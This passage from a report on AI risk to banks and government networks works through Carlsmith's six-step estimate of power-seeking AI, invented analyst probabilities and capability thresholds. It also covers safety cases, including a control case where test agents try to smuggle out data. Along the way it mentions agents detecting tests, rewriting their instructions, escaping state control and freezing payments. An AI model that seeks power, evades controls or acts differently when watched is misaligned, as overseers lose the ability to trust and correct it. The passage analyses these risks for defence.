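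Prominent people had earlier given similar figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and a figure of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Amodei later objected that no fixed probability can account for what developers do. This is a fair objection, but the Delphi study partly addresses it by giving one estimate with precautions and another without.

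### Carlsmith's six steps

Comparing two people's overall estimates of a risk does not show where their reasoning differs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, splits the risk into steps and gives each one a probability. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence by 2070.

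| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
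| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. Reviewers who put their own numbers into the same steps got results from far below 0.01% to above 75%, but the method let readers compare their answers one step at a time.

For banks and governments, the most useful figure is the 14% after the fourth step, because it covers $1 trillion of damage, which is on the scale of CyberChain Reaction. But it is not an estimate of how likely this report's scenario is, because the damage could take any form, the deadline is 2070, and the steps leave out cases where a trusted AI fails without seeking power.

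### A chain for banks and government networks

The same method can describe the scenario in more detail. The example below uses invented numbers for a five-year period and two analysts, one worried and one doubtful.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Worried | Doubtful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system has, or gains, enough access to stop a shared payment system or several agencies' networks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
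| It uses that access harmfully, through misalignment or a pure malfunction | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Services fail across a whole country | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| People need more than a week to regain control | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The worried analyst's total is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%,

and the doubtful analyst's is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

The two overall estimates differ by a factor of 150, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one step. Several moderate disagreements in the same direction are enough to make one person see a serious national risk and the other a remote one.

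The last two steps account for most of the gap. If the doubtful analyst accepted the worried one's figures for both, the total would rise to 0.8% and the gap would shrink to a factor of 7.5. Accepting the first two figures instead would raise the total to only 0.3% and leave a factor of 20. These figures suggest that the analysts would learn more by studying how far failures spread and how fast banks can recover than by arguing about AI systems' goals. GovAI's study of the power grid is relevant to the third step, at least for deliberate attacks, and a drill in which a bank works without its AI would be relevant to the fourth.

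People who believe that an AI would attack might disagree with security specialists mainly on the second step, in which case research on misalignment would matter more. The table makes it possible to check this. It also exposes weak reasoning among people who are worried. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could reach a total of about 6% by guessing 50% for each of the four steps, since those guesses multiply to 6.25%.

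### Shared causes and other routes

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Analysts can easily forget this and estimate each step by itself. For example, if an AI has already gained dangerous access and misused it, that is evidence that the organisations involved were careless, and careless organisations are also likely to have poor backups.

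Suppose the doubtful analyst makes this mistake. The four figures are correct as averages, but there is a 10% chance that competition has made organisations careless everywhere. In that case, the steps have probabilities of 0.65, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. Otherwise, they are 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, but the chance of the whole sequence is

0.1 × (0.65² × 0.55²) + 0.9 × (0.15² × 0.05²) ≈ 0.013.

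The result is 1.3%, or 32 times the original answer. Nearly all of it comes from the careless world, which averaging hides. The two analysts' estimates now differ by a factor of less than five, down from 150. A shared cause can also lower the probability. If the AI's early failures frightened people into preparing, the later steps would be less likely than their average probabilities.

A chain also describes only one route to a disaster, and a country might reach it by another. An AI could stop a service nationwide by disabling one central system, without any failure spreading from bank to bank. A state could lose control of an agent inside another country's networks, as Nakasone suggested. If there were five independent routes, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. If each had a 0.04% chance, it would be about 0.2%.

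The routes are not independent, though. A good manual backup would help at the end of all five, so an analyst who treated them as unrelated would overstate the risk whenever backups were good everywhere or bad everywhere. Adding up the routes can also count one event twice, for example if an attack on a central system begins with an agent that a state has lost control of. A better method is to draw all the routes as a tree and mark the causes they share. STPA, the safety method applied earlier to the fraud-blocking AI, can help find the branches but does not supply probabilities.

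Combining likelihood with severity widens the spread further. With a severity of $13.3 trillion, the worried analyst expects an average loss of about $800 billion over five years and the doubtful one about $5 billion. If the worried analyst uses Maria's $25.4 trillion and the doubtful one uses Sandy's $1.28 trillion, the figures become $1.5 trillion and $0.5 billion, a 3,000-fold difference. Precautions that removed most of the risk for a few hundred million dollars would be worthwhile even on the lowest figure, but the analysts would disagree about any that cost $100 billion.

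### Capability thresholds

Because probability estimates vary so much, AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company names an ability that could enable severe harm, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research.

People can agree on a capability threshold without agreeing on the odds of disaster, but choosing the right capability is difficult. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, or how advanced each would have to be to pose a danger. The EU Code and the International AI Safety Report both include deception, self-replication, AI research and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), but neither establishes what level of each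 would be dangerous.

Thresholds are also hard to apply promptly. Anthropic may have crossed its research threshold months before it publicly acknowledged being close. The dates forecast in Halstead and Righetti's survey soon looked too late as newer models appeared.

Capability thresholds are better for assessing the risk from a misaligned attacker than the risk from a trusted system. An attacker would need great skill to break into a payment system and resist removal. The fraud-blocking AI needed very little skill to stop thousands of wage payments, because the bank had given it the power to do so. A bank could reject every model that crossed a threshold and still cause a disaster with a weaker one.

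### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For an AI system, the argument might be that it is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, or that people have good reason to trust it.

Korbak, Clymer and colleagues drafted an example of the second kind in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025). A hypothetical company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out secret data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to do this, and the company measures how often its controls stop them. The case depends on three claims: the testers brought out the model's full abilities, the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and the company was cautious in applying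 the test results to real use.

For a bank, a similar case might begin with the cap that let an AI freeze no more than 4,800 accounts without approval. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance each year of trying to freeze far more, and the cap fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of a mass freeze is 1 in 10,000 a year. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one bad update breaks both the AI and the cap, the total chance is 11 times as high. Whoever writes the case has to look for such an update, just as the analyst with four probabilities had to look for carelessness.

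Testing alone can rarely establish such small numbers. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a dangerous action, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million clean runs. Even then, a bank with a million tasks a month might see a dangerous action every month. The result would also mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested.

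Self-improvement makes this harder, because the three million runs tested the agent only as it was at the time. If the agent rewrites its instructions every week, the bank has to repeat the tests weekly or show that the changes cannot affect the result. Relying on the cap is easier to justify, because it limits the damage however much the agent has changed, as long as the agent cannot change the cap.
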